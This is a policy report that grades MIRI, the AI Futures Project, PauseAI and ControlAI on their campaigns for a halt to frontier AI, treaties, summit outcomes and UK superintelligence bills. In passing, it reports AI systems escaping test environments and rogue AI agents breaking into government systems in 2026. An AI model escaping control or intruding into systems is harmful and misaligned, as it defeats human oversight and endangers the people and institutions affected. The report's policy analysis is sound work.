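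Much of Congress became interested in AI risk after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that went viral. His resignation cannot explain Casar's support, because Casar and Sanders had already announced their bill on 3 September (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The summer's escapes, Sanders and the book remain possible causes, and all three may have played a part. This report grades the book's role in Casar's support as a "plausible contribution". The grade would rise to "documented contribution" if Casar said publicly that the book had persuaded him.

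Soares told New York magazine, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that he had arranged to meet one representative in Washington in September 2026 and about six came, "frantically asking a bunch of questions". They wanted to know how much time was left and what they should do, and Soares thought they were asking for the first time.

If he was right, a year of publicity for the book had either not reached those six members or not worried them enough to act. Coxon's resignation and the summer's incidents probably did more to make them seek answers. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* quotes a policy adviser who thought Coxon was the first researcher most politicians had heard from about the threat. But the members went to Soares for answers, and he had a book, a draft treaty and years of practice explaining both. MIRI was ready for the kind of moment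 for which Jason Green-Lowe had wanted to prepare the Center for AI Policy.

MIRI's statements since September 2026 fit this second account better than they fit a story in which the book won over Congress. *Meeting the moment*, a post on MIRI's website, begins by announcing that the global conversation on AI has started, and links this to Coxon's resignation, the rogue AI incidents, and calls from AI executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown. In a separate policy statement, which Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed, Scher wrote that the danger had become known in the policy world "only recently".

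### Scoring the halt, the treaty and the argument

MIRI's goals for governments and its goal of spreading its argument have had very different results.

| Goal | Grade | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| International halt to frontier AI development | Not met | No major power has stopped frontier training |
| Treaty to enforce a halt | Not met | MIRI has a draft, but no government has adopted it |
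| "Off switch", the fallback goal | Not met | No international system exists for stopping a dangerous training run |
| Spread of the argument | Partly met | Politicians and journalists discuss the risk openly, but few accept MIRI's conclusion |

The American government openly opposes a halt. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, the day before Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, "We will only encourage superintelligence." According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he seemed not to know that the word had a technical meaning, and wanted to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents. His speech opposed MIRI's goal but did not undo any existing limit on training, so the grade is "not met" rather than "reversed".

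Prospects for a treaty are slightly better. The United States and China began a dialogue on AI in September, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. Sanders had urged Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate an AI treaty, citing the arms agreement between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev (Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026)). But a dialogue is far less than a treaty that requires both countries to stop training their best models.

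The off switch is the hardest goal to assess. Soares told Exame that the June export controls on two Anthropic models were an encouraging sign. The controls showed that a government could act quickly against a particular model, but they did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. MIRI had asked for international controls on computing power that could stop any dangerous project.

MIRI's argument has spread. An observer quoted by Mowshowitz said that senators at a subcommittee hearing on rogue AI in autumn 2026 understood why letting AI systems build their own successors might be dangerous, and that one asked whether Congress should simply make this illegal. The observer added that the senators did not necessarily go as far as discussing extinction. MIRI had a more ambitious goal, which was for policymakers to understand that building superintelligence would kill everyone and to legislate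 accordingly. The Sanders-Casar bill comes closest to that, although its pause would end once a domestic regulator had written safety rules.

MIRI's role in spreading the argument is a "plausible contribution". The book became a bestseller, Sherman used it in Congress, and MIRI reports that the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson endorsed a treaty banning superintelligence at the end of a debate that included Soares. However, the sudden rise in political interest came a year after the book and within weeks of several more dramatic events.

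MIRI's strategy of using blunt language has had mixed results so far. In 2025 Green-Lowe reported that congressional aides would not discuss a ban, but by September 2026 two members of Congress had written one. At a Future of Life Institute conference that month, Casar's call to ban uncontrollable AI won several rounds of applause, according to The New Republic's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*. Lori Trahan offered the same audience a small first step, and her bill, unlike the ban, had a Republican co-author.

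### What the critics of 2024 got right

Many readers of MIRI's 2024 announcement welcomed it, but one commenter predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would only discourage people from doing technical research. Another asked how confident MIRI was that a research organisation could make a difference in policy.

The prediction about MIRI's influence was too pessimistic. MIRI has reached members of Congress, national security officials and a large public audience, which is more than most research institutes manage. It has not yet changed what any government does about frontier AI, so a critic who was predicting its influence on final outcomes is still right.

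The worry about research has more support. In January 2024, Bourgon promised that MIRI would continue its alignment research and expand the research team. By June, MIRI had dropped its Agent Foundations team, which did theoretical work on how intelligent systems reason and make decisions. A commenter on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter had drafted an open letter against the decision, because they thought this work might be critical if AI systems could one day help with it. After talking to the team, the commenter decided the team would be better off in an independent organisation than in one that had lost hope in its work.

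By the end of 2025, MIRI supported only a small amount of alignment research. It budgeted $2.3 million for research in 2026, most of it for studying how governments could control AI. The pivot only partly explains this, because MIRI had started to cut back its alignment programme in late 2020, more than three years before it announced the pivot. Without the pivot, MIRI might have spent some of the money on new research, or it might have kept shrinking.

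It is much harder to tell whether MIRI discouraged researchers elsewhere, because nobody can count those who would have joined the field had MIRI been more hopeful. One commenter on the strategy update thought alignment might be solvable within ten years, and said that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had tried truly original approaches. In a field that small, losing even a few people to policy work or despair could matter.

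Another commenter feared that if alignment seemed to make progress over the next few years, people who had heard MIRI insist that it was too hard might stop listening to its other warnings. The escapes from test environments in 2026 have mostly spared MIRI this problem by making its warnings sound more credible. Soares argues that even well-behaved systems would prove little. He thinks today's AI is safe only because it would fail if it tried to destroy humanity. This makes his position hard to test, because good behaviour by weaker models can never count strongly against it.

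### The AI Futures Project's plan for a temporary pause

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, used forecasting to reach a similar recommendation. Its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he thought the company was behaving irresponsibly, according to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. In 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which unchecked AI progress ends in disaster for humanity. Its July 2026 follow-up, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes what governments should do instead.

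Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree to pause frontier AI research for a couple of years while they put safeguards in place. The plan includes ways to stop China and other countries from cheating, some of which Semafor called "pretty far-out". "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. After the pause, AI development would continue and produce enormous economic growth.

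MIRI and the AI Futures Project both think the two countries must act together and verify each other's compliance, but they disagree about how long the halt should last. MIRI's halt has no end date, while Plan A assumes that a few years of preparation could make further progress acceptable. Politicians may find a temporary pause easier to support, but given MIRI's view of the problem, it would fail if alignment were still unsolved when training resumed.

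Semafor's reviewer thought the plan read "a bit like a fairy tale", because it depends on world leaders setting aside politics, self-interest and greed. The same objection applies at least as strongly to MIRI's treaty. The reviewer also suggested that a hopeful message about prosperity might persuade more people than fear had. Kokotajlo replied that the group's purpose was careful analysis and that he hoped "more savvy people" would turn it into something inspiring.

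The AI Futures Project has therefore made only a partial pivot. It now recommends a policy but leaves most of the persuading to others. Kokotajlo has done some himself, including testifying at the Senate hearing on rogue AI that autumn. The group's goal of a joint pause, proposed five months earlier, is "not met" as of December 2026.

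## PauseAI and the international AI summits

PauseAI wants a treaty much like the one MIRI has drafted, but it campaigns through street protests and letters from volunteers to their representatives. It hoped that governments would negotiate the treaty at the international AI summits, which began in Britain in November 2023. By December 2026 governments had held four of these summits, and none had produced a binding agreement.

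### The treaty and the plan for getting it

Besides the ban on training beyond the level of GPT-4, PauseAI wants an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need the agency's approval to release new models or to start any training run above a certain size. PauseAI gives 1 billion parameters as an example, which would include models small enough to run on a phone. To detect secret training, governments would track AI chips, inspect data centres and chip factories, monitor energy use and encourage whistleblowers.

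PauseAI argues in *Why we need AI Safety Summits* that only a summit can bring about a true pause, because countries have to meet in person to negotiate a treaty. It cites the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the 2001 Stockholm Convention, which banned or restricted several long-lasting pollutants. Both treaties worked, but neither required rival powers to give up a technology they considered vital to their economies and armed forces.

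Some supporters of a treaty think governments would never accept an immediate pause. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional treaty instead, under which countries would pause only if the risk of losing control became too high.

In a mid-2026 fundraising appeal, PauseAI's leaders wrote that a pause needs five things: visible public demand, agreement among experts and other elites, political will in several major powers, a technical plan, and an organisation that can turn a crisis into political action. PauseAI hopes to help with public demand, political will and the response to a crisis. It leaves most expert persuasion and treaty drafting to others, including MIRI and ControlAI.

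### Money, volunteers and marches

PauseAI reports that it has run on less than $600,000 in total since 2023. That is roughly $200,000 a year, about an eighth of the Center for AI Policy's budget. In mid-2026 it had enough money to last until October, and a further donation was expected to add about two months. These figures exclude PauseAI US, which is a separate organisation with its own leaders. One critic of the funding appeal argued that donors must consider PauseAI US when judging PauseAI, because the two share a name and much of their history.

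PauseAI has spread widely for its size, with more than 15 national groups. It says around 200 people apply to volunteer each month. Since December 2025 it has had a small paid executive team led by Maxime Fournes, who previously worked in machine learning.

Volunteers do most of PauseAI's lobbying. The group gives them an online tool for sending a personalised email to a politician in under a minute. Its German chapter says it has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. A founder of the Australian chapter recalled spending about six hours on a first email to a politician. At the meeting that followed, the politician's staff said no constituent had ever raised AI with them. If so, even a few letters might stand out.

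Only a handful of people attended PauseAI's first protest, in May 2023. A year later the group organised protests in 13 countries on one day, but Gordon counted only about 20 people at the one in London (*Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, 2024). In February 2026 about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. It was the biggest AI protest Britain had seen, though very small by the standards of London marches for other causes.

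PauseAI organised the February march with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI. Transformer found that many marchers were worried about data centres' water use or AI companies copying artists' work. PauseAI later claimed that people who came because of present-day harms decided for themselves, at the assembly after the march, that they wanted a pause. One participant disputed this, saying the organisers had agreed on the demand beforehand and nobody seemed to change their mind. The turnout is therefore a poor measure of support for PauseAI's treaty.

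### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Safety became a smaller part of the agenda at each summit.

| Summit | What participants signed | Binding? | Place of safety on the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration by 28 countries, including the United States and China | No | The main subject |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Statement by 27 countries; safety commitments by 16 companies | No | One of three themes, with innovation and inclusion |
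| Paris, February 2025 | Statement by about 60 countries and organisations, including China but not the United States or Britain | No | One of five tracks |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration by more than 80 countries, including the United States and China | No | One of seven working groups |

Before the Bletchley Park summit, PauseAI announced a rally in London to call for a "global moratorium" (Foot, 2023, *New Pause AI demand for moratorium*). It protested at the summit site on the first day. PauseAI (2023) demanded an immediate and indefinite pause on frontier research, with rules that would apply before training began. It also asked companies to say publicly that they would support a pause in principle.

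The British government had already ruled out a pause. Matt Clifford, who organised the summit for the prime minister, had called one "premature" and said he did not expect "hard controls". Most delegates may not have seen the protesters, since *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…* (Rowley, 2023) reports that high metal fences and road blocks closed off the park. In the Bletchley Declaration, the countries acknowledged that AI might be hard to control but did not promise to limit its development.

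In *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)*, PauseAI called for a treaty to pause AI development until people understood the risks better. Its protests a week before the summit also aimed to get ministers to attend, because some were not planning to. The countries that signed the Seoul statement agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, but they did not start negotiating a treaty.

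The companies promised more than the governments did. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, setting out which risks it considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those limits. This was the closest any of the four summits came to a pause, but the commitments were voluntary and each company chose its own limits.

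The Seoul commitments are best graded "partly met". OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft had published their promised safety frameworks by the Paris summit, but several other signatories had not. The promise to stop is much harder to check, because each company decides whether its own model has crossed the threshold for stopping.

In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. PauseAI ran a campaign accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its promises, and its British chapter organised an open letter that 60 policymakers signed. Google replied that it was keeping its Seoul commitments, which were vague about the role of governments in testing. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The campaign plausibly contributed to that decision,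 though Google might have made it anyway.

In November 2024 the American and British governments held smaller meetings on AI safety in San Francisco. PauseAI asked British officials to "Come back from San Francisco with a treaty". This was unrealistic because the meetings were for sharing technical knowledge and China did not belong to the network of government institutes that met there.

France had already postponed its summit by three months and renamed it the AI Action Summit, dropping the word "safety". According to PauseAI, the summit's leader, Anne Bouverot, dismissed "alarmist discourse" and compared worries about AI safety to the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000. PauseAI correctly predicted that the summit would not lead to the rules it wanted. The final statement was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable. Britain refused to sign, complaining that the text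 contained too little about national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, used his speech to warn against excessive regulation. PauseAI Australia traces its beginnings to a protest in Melbourne about the summit's lack of safety commitments.

PauseAI ran its first coordinated international campaign for the New Delhi summit. Twelve chapters took part, and supporters sent thousands of emails to politicians in 14 countries. The Australian organisers' modest aim was for their government to get the leading AI powers talking about sensible safety measures. India named the event the AI Impact Summit and focused it on spreading AI's benefits, especially to developing countries. The United States signed the declaration this time, but the text relied on voluntary cooperation and placed no limits on frontier models.

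### Speeches and commitments in autumn 2026

AI safety returned to the top of the diplomatic agenda at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, after the Hugging Face hack. Most of what happened there was talk, as Aguirre (2026) describes in *Statement*. A UN scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling". Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for common testing standards. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

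The week's main written result was a declaration that 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, adopted on 21 September. It called for compulsory tests before release, independent evaluation of models and shared reporting of serious incidents. It did not call for AI development to slow down or pause, according to enikos.gr's *AI*. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said he would like a new body similar to the IAEA, but the declaration only asks UN members to consider creating an international organisation.

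Neither the United States nor China joined the call to keep AI under human control. Britain, France and Italy were also missing at the launch, as DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reported. Two months later, a UN committee struggled to agree on a much weaker draft resolution, which would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. It passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after both the United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Even governments that regulate AI strictly at home disagree on where to negotiate about it.

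The United States and China made more progress with each other. At a summit in Washington in late September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other were unclear. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) still thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

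Campaigners tried to influence the next meeting between the two presidents, in Shenzhen on 19 November. PauseAI's French branch planned a march through Paris from the American embassy to the Chinese one (Boero 2026, *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*). The same day, another group, Stop The AI Race, held a protest outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, where about 150 people demanded a treaty (enikos.gr, *«Stop The AI Race»*).

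Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports an interview in which the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance. Bessent added that cooperation on military safeguards would not stop either country from seeking a technological advantage.

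PauseAI's treaty goal is rated "not met". The incident channel is for emergencies and the Shenzhen understanding covers only military decisions, so both countries can keep training larger models. The proposed agency is also rated "not met", since 22 countries have agreed only that the UN should consider something similar. These small steps could still lead to stronger agreements. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* points out that nuclear arms control also took several treaties over decades.

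### Why governments held the summits

PauseAI describes the Bletchley Park summit as an early success. It says its "primary goal" was to persuade one government to organise such a meeting, and that Britain announced the summit five weeks after PauseAI's first protest. PauseAI published this account after the summit, so the goal cannot count as one stated in advance.

The dates also make the claim less convincing. The earliest protest on PauseAI's list began on 19 May 2023, and Britain announced the summit 19 days later, on 7 June. A government could hardly have noticed a few protesters, changed its policy and prepared an international summit in that time.

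Other factors better explain Britain's decision. In April, members of the European Parliament had publicly called for a global summit. Rishi Sunak had made AI a government priority, according to the Wikipedia article *AI Safety Summit*, and wanted Britain to lead in both developing and regulating it. In late May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and a week before the announcement all three signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

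Safety lost its place on the agenda as the summits grew larger because the later hosts had interests of their own. South Korea and France, which had offered at Bletchley Park to hold the next summits, both had AI industries to promote. President Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. India wanted to speak for developing countries that feared missing out on the technology.

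No host government appears to have cited the protests as a reason for holding a summit or for anything in its final text. The declaration by Finland, Norway and their partners cites the Hugging Face hack, not the protests, as the reason for acting. PauseAI's grade for the summits and the 2026 diplomacy is "no evidence of contribution".

### Can protests lead to a treaty?

PauseAI thinks politicians have failed to act mainly because voters have not pressed them to. Its leaders cite a conference they held at the European Parliament in February 2026, where Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green member, agreed with them but asked for more public support. They concluded that a good briefing can convince politicians without giving them a reason to take risks, and that letters and protests from voters can provide one.

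This is plausible, and it fits the Australian volunteer's experience. But Bricmont is only one politician, and asking campaigners to find more supporters can be a polite way of turning them down. PauseAI got a more concrete response from Brando Benifei, who had helped lead the Parliament's work on the AI Act. PauseAI says he suggested extending the EU's code of practice so that it could restrict development once models passed certain capability thresholds. A formal proposal from him to do this would be a useful intermediate outcome.

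The most serious objection is that PauseAI works mostly in the wrong countries. A treaty would need the United States and China, but PauseAI has no chapter in China and leaves campaigning in the United States to PauseAI US. Its volunteers reply that other governments can press both countries to negotiate, and that a country like Australia, an American ally that trades heavily with China, may have some influence over both. Nobody has good evidence of how much such pressure achieves.

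Governments can also act without a mass movement. In June 2026, the United States restricted access to two Anthropic models even though no public campaign had demanded it. Fournes conceded that politicians sometimes act without pressure from voters, but argued that a decision made by one leader is easy to undo. The government lifted those restrictions after 18 days. PauseAI's leaders also admit that countries agreed to limit human cloning without much public pressure. They think AI is different because companies and governments have far more to gain by continuing to develop it.

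PauseAI lacks some advantages that activists against genetically modified crops had in Europe in the late 1990s. Small groups of these activists helped turn Europeans against the crops, and the EU then approved no new ones for several years. The activists had allies in government, especially in Green parties, and supermarkets could respond to customers by removing products from their shelves. Individual countries could also ban the crops without waiting for a treaty. PauseAI has few comparable allies, and a country that stopped training frontier models alone would have no assurance that its rivals would do the same.

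PauseAI's strategy depends on having a movement ready when a crisis makes people pay attention. Fournes thought that moment had come in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and called it "the kind of chance we have dreamed of". The newsletter Understanding AI, which quoted him, judged a global treaty unlikely in the short term. In November PauseAI's British chapter marched through London again, and Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* put the turnout in the hundreds. The February march was about the same size, so the surge of public interest had not yet brought a comparable rise in turnout.

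## ControlAI's briefings of British parliamentarians

ControlAI has built its British campaign on briefings, though PauseAI's leaders doubt that briefings alone give politicians a reason to take risks. ControlAI ends each briefing by asking the politician to take a small risk by signing a public statement about superintelligence. By May 2026, 125 politicians had signed. In September a Labour MP introduced a ban on superintelligence that ControlAI had drafted, but the government opposes it.

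### From a cold email to a bill

The campaign in Parliament has five steps:

1. Staff write to parliamentarians they have never met.
2. They brief those who agree to a meeting, usually with two ControlAI staff present.
3. They ask each one to sign the campaign's statement.
4. They encourage signatories to speak out, for example in a debate or a newspaper article.
5. They help supporters draft amendments and bills.

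ControlAI began without contacts in Parliament, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* by García Martínez, who leads the briefings. Several MPs and aides who saw the statement early on warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win. Once there were 40 or 50, they started introducing ControlAI to their colleagues, and meetings became easier to get.

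The four-sentence statement first notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, as many did in May 2023. It then contrasts specialised AI, which helps science and the economy, with superintelligent systems that "would compromise national and global security", and asks Britain to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

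A politician can therefore sign without predicting extinction or supporting a ban. ControlAI wants much more than regulation. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, argued in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that governments must prohibit superintelligence worldwide and that merely pacing AI would do nothing about the threat. García Martínez says staff moved on to the case for a ban as parliamentarians came to understand the problem.

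Some supporters may not want to go as far as ControlAI. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, described the Labour peer Luciana Berger as leading the campaign. For Berger, success meant large investment in British AI, formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and "guardrails". A signature is only weak evidence that a politician supports ControlAI's final goal, though it is good evidence that they take superintelligence seriously.

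### What the numbers show

Of the 125 people who had signed by 5 May 2026, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. In the most detailed account of the campaign, lgonza and a co-author report that ControlAI held more than 160 meetings and had about three staff working on them.

They date the campaign from December 2024. Three people working for 16 months is 48 staff-months, so the campaign gained 2.6 signatures per staff-month. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024, which would lower the figure to about 2.1. Either rate is impressive for a group that started with no contacts.

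ControlAI gained signatures more slowly after January 2026, although García Martínez wrote early that year that the message was spreading "faster and faster". It had more than 110 by the end of January, after about 14 months, which is roughly eight a month. It then added at most 15 by early May, or about five a month. Staff may have spent more time on amendments and the case for a ban, or they may already have reached most of the politicians who were easiest to persuade.

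lgonza and the co-author also calculate that ControlAI had signed up about 8.9 per cent of all parliamentarians. This looks too high. The Commons has 650 members and the Lords roughly 800, and the three devolved legislatures had 279 seats before the elections of May 2026. That makes about 1,730, of whom 125 is just over 7 per cent. At Westminster alone, the share was about 6.4 per cent. A figure of 8.9 per cent implies a total of about 1,400, which is close to the size of the two Westminster houses, so the authors may have counted the devolved signatories but left out their legislatures.

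About 48.5 per cent of the politicians who met ControlAI and did not already support its campaign signed after the meeting. These politicians had agreed to discuss superintelligence with a campaign group, so they were probably more curious or worried than their colleagues. Andrea Miotti (2026) wrote that ControlAI had first approached every British lawmaker. If so, only about one in ten accepted a meeting. Nobody knows how many of the others would have signed after one, so ControlAI could not expect to win half of Parliament by briefing all of it.

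The rate also leaves out politicians who signed without a meeting or before theirs began, who were presumably the easiest to persuade. There seem to have been many of them, since even if all 160 meetings counted towards the rate, they would account for only about 78 signatures, leaving some 47 gained in other ways. Emails from constituents produced an estimated five to ten of these, and introductions from colleagues may explain many of the rest.

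### The comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author based their praise for the campaign's speed and efficiency on a comparison with eight others, which they chose for variety in method, size and political setting. All eight were well known and fairly successful, so the authors did not make ControlAI look good by picking failures. But the campaigns counted very different things as support.

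The last column of the table divides the number of MPs by the length of the campaign in years.

| Campaign | What counted as support | Reported support | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signing the statement | 125 parliamentarians in 16 months | About 35 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | Backing a specific bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers in 5.5 years | About 35 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | Backing a referendum | 87 MPs in a year | 87 |
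| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate) | Signing a parliamentary motion | 412 MPs in 3.5 years | About 118 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Accepting broad principles | More than 130 MPs at its peak, after 15 years | About 9 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signing open letters | About 50 signatories in 3 years | At most 17 |
| Results UK (global poverty) | Joining cross-party groups | More than 375 parliamentarians in 40 years | Unknown |
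| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Signing an online pledge | 1,152 local councillors in 2 months | None |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | A voter's pledge | 223,737 voters in a year | None |

ControlAI gained supporters among MPs no faster than Zero Hour and much more slowly than the People's Pledge or the Big Ask. When peers and members of the devolved legislatures are included, ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year, compared with 45 for Zero Hour. However, peers do not answer to voters, and the devolved legislatures have no power over national security.

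The claim about efficiency has a similar weakness. ControlAI won about 31 supporters of all kinds for each year of staff time spent on Parliament. Zero Hour had one or two people on this work, so its figure was between 22 and 45. ControlAI may be as efficient as Zero Hour, but these estimates are too rough to show that it is more efficient.

ControlAI did have a harder subject than Zero Hour or the People's Pledge, and this is the paper's best argument. Zero Hour began after Parliament had adopted a net zero target and declared a climate emergency. Polls showed that 61 per cent of the public already wanted a referendum when the People's Pledge started. When ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI.

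The Big Ask matters most because it achieved its final goal. Friends of the Earth launched it in May 2005 and got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs. Within 18 months the government had announced a climate bill, and in November 2008 the bill became the Climate Change Act, the world's first national law to set binding climate targets. Two years after its first briefings, ControlAI had won over far fewer MPs and had no government bill. It also had far fewer staff than Friends of the Earth, which employed at least 120 people during its campaign.

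The authors have ties to ControlAI through Torchbearer Community, and they took their figures on the campaign from ControlAI's own website, impact report and staff. They also recommend that donors give ControlAI more money, so an independent assessment would be useful.

### Debates and the "kill switch"

The House of Lords discussed superintelligence in two debates in January 2026, one of them about an international moratorium. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* credits the organization with prompting both. García Martínez is more cautious, noting that deepfakes and the speed of AI progress had also drawn parliamentarians' attention. ControlAI's role in the debates rates as a "plausible contribution".

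The Commons chamber held its first debate on regulating advanced AI on 19 November, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026). Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, called for binding rules on the most powerful systems, as ControlAI's statement does. By then rogue AI agents had broken into government systems in Australia and the United States, which gave MPs a strong reason to hold a debate apart from ControlAI's briefings.

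ControlAI was more directly involved in NC12, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill that updates security rules for essential services. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, tabled the amendment in March 2026, and eleven MPs from three parties backed it.

NC12 would have let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system in an emergency, such as a threat of large-scale loss of life. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Operators could have challenged an order in the High Court. The government would also have had to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence.

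In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer whom ControlAI lists as a supporter, proposed a similar power in the Lords. The government rejected it, and the Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off", as Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports. Shutting down British data centres would not stop people from building or misusing AI elsewhere.

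A software company executive raised a different objection in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, arguing that large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, so shutting them all down to stop one agent could do more harm than the agent. The executive added that a kill switch would not have prevented the year's best-known escapes, which resulted from badly configured tests. Both objections have some merit, but neither fully answers Miotti, who wanted the power for cases where attackers were using British data centres or someone was building superintelligence in one.

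On 19 October the government tabled its own AI amendment to the same bill. It wanted to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thought the amendment would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refused. In *Cyber security*, Miller, who runs a company that monitors AI agents, thought the clause too weak because it covers incidents but leaves the reporting of near misses voluntary. When an MP asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

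ControlAI plausibly contributed to this clause, since its supporters had already spent months trying to add AI to the bill. The Hugging Face hack is a more likely cause, and Miller writes that many people see it as the reason.

### Sobel's bill

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI wrote it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The bill would make it a crime to develop or run superintelligence in Britain, punishable by large fines or prison, and would require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

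The bill would ban superintelligence, which it defines as any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it was able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities. This definition avoids a computing threshold that might soon be out of date, but nobody can easily tell whether an unfinished system will have such abilities. The bill would therefore also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that someone might use to build such a system.

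Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In May, 93 members of the two houses had signed the milder statement, so the ban kept a surprisingly large share of that support. ControlAI's gradual approach may have persuaded many of them, although the summer's incidents had also made a ban easier to defend.

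Sobel introduced the bill through a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. Such bills rarely pass without the government's help, because ministers control most of the time in the Commons. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The second reading was due on 13 November, and in early December the government was still arguing against a law on frontier AI.

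### Labour's promise and the government's position

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the companies developing the most powerful AI models. In its statement, ControlAI asks the party to keep this promise. Labour has not done so under either Keir Starmer or Burnham, who replaced him in July 2026, as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes.

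Companies had much better access to ministers than ControlAI did. Between October 2024 and December 2025, ministers recorded at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI, according to lgonza and a co-author. Ministers at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which led on AI policy, recorded 314 meetings with the industry and its supporters and none with ControlAI. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, more than all groups from outside the industry combined.

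The paper acknowledges that this is not a fair comparison, because ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers, whose meetings do not appear in public records. Ministers also have good reasons to meet companies. But the figures show a weakness in ControlAI's method, because backbenchers can table an amendment but ministers usually decide whether it passes. ControlAI has briefed the prime minister's office, but it has far less access than the industry.

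Ministers' language changed a great deal in the autumn of 2026. In September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told a committee chairman that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, replied that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction* reports that in early December he said he was "incredibly worried" about human extinction.

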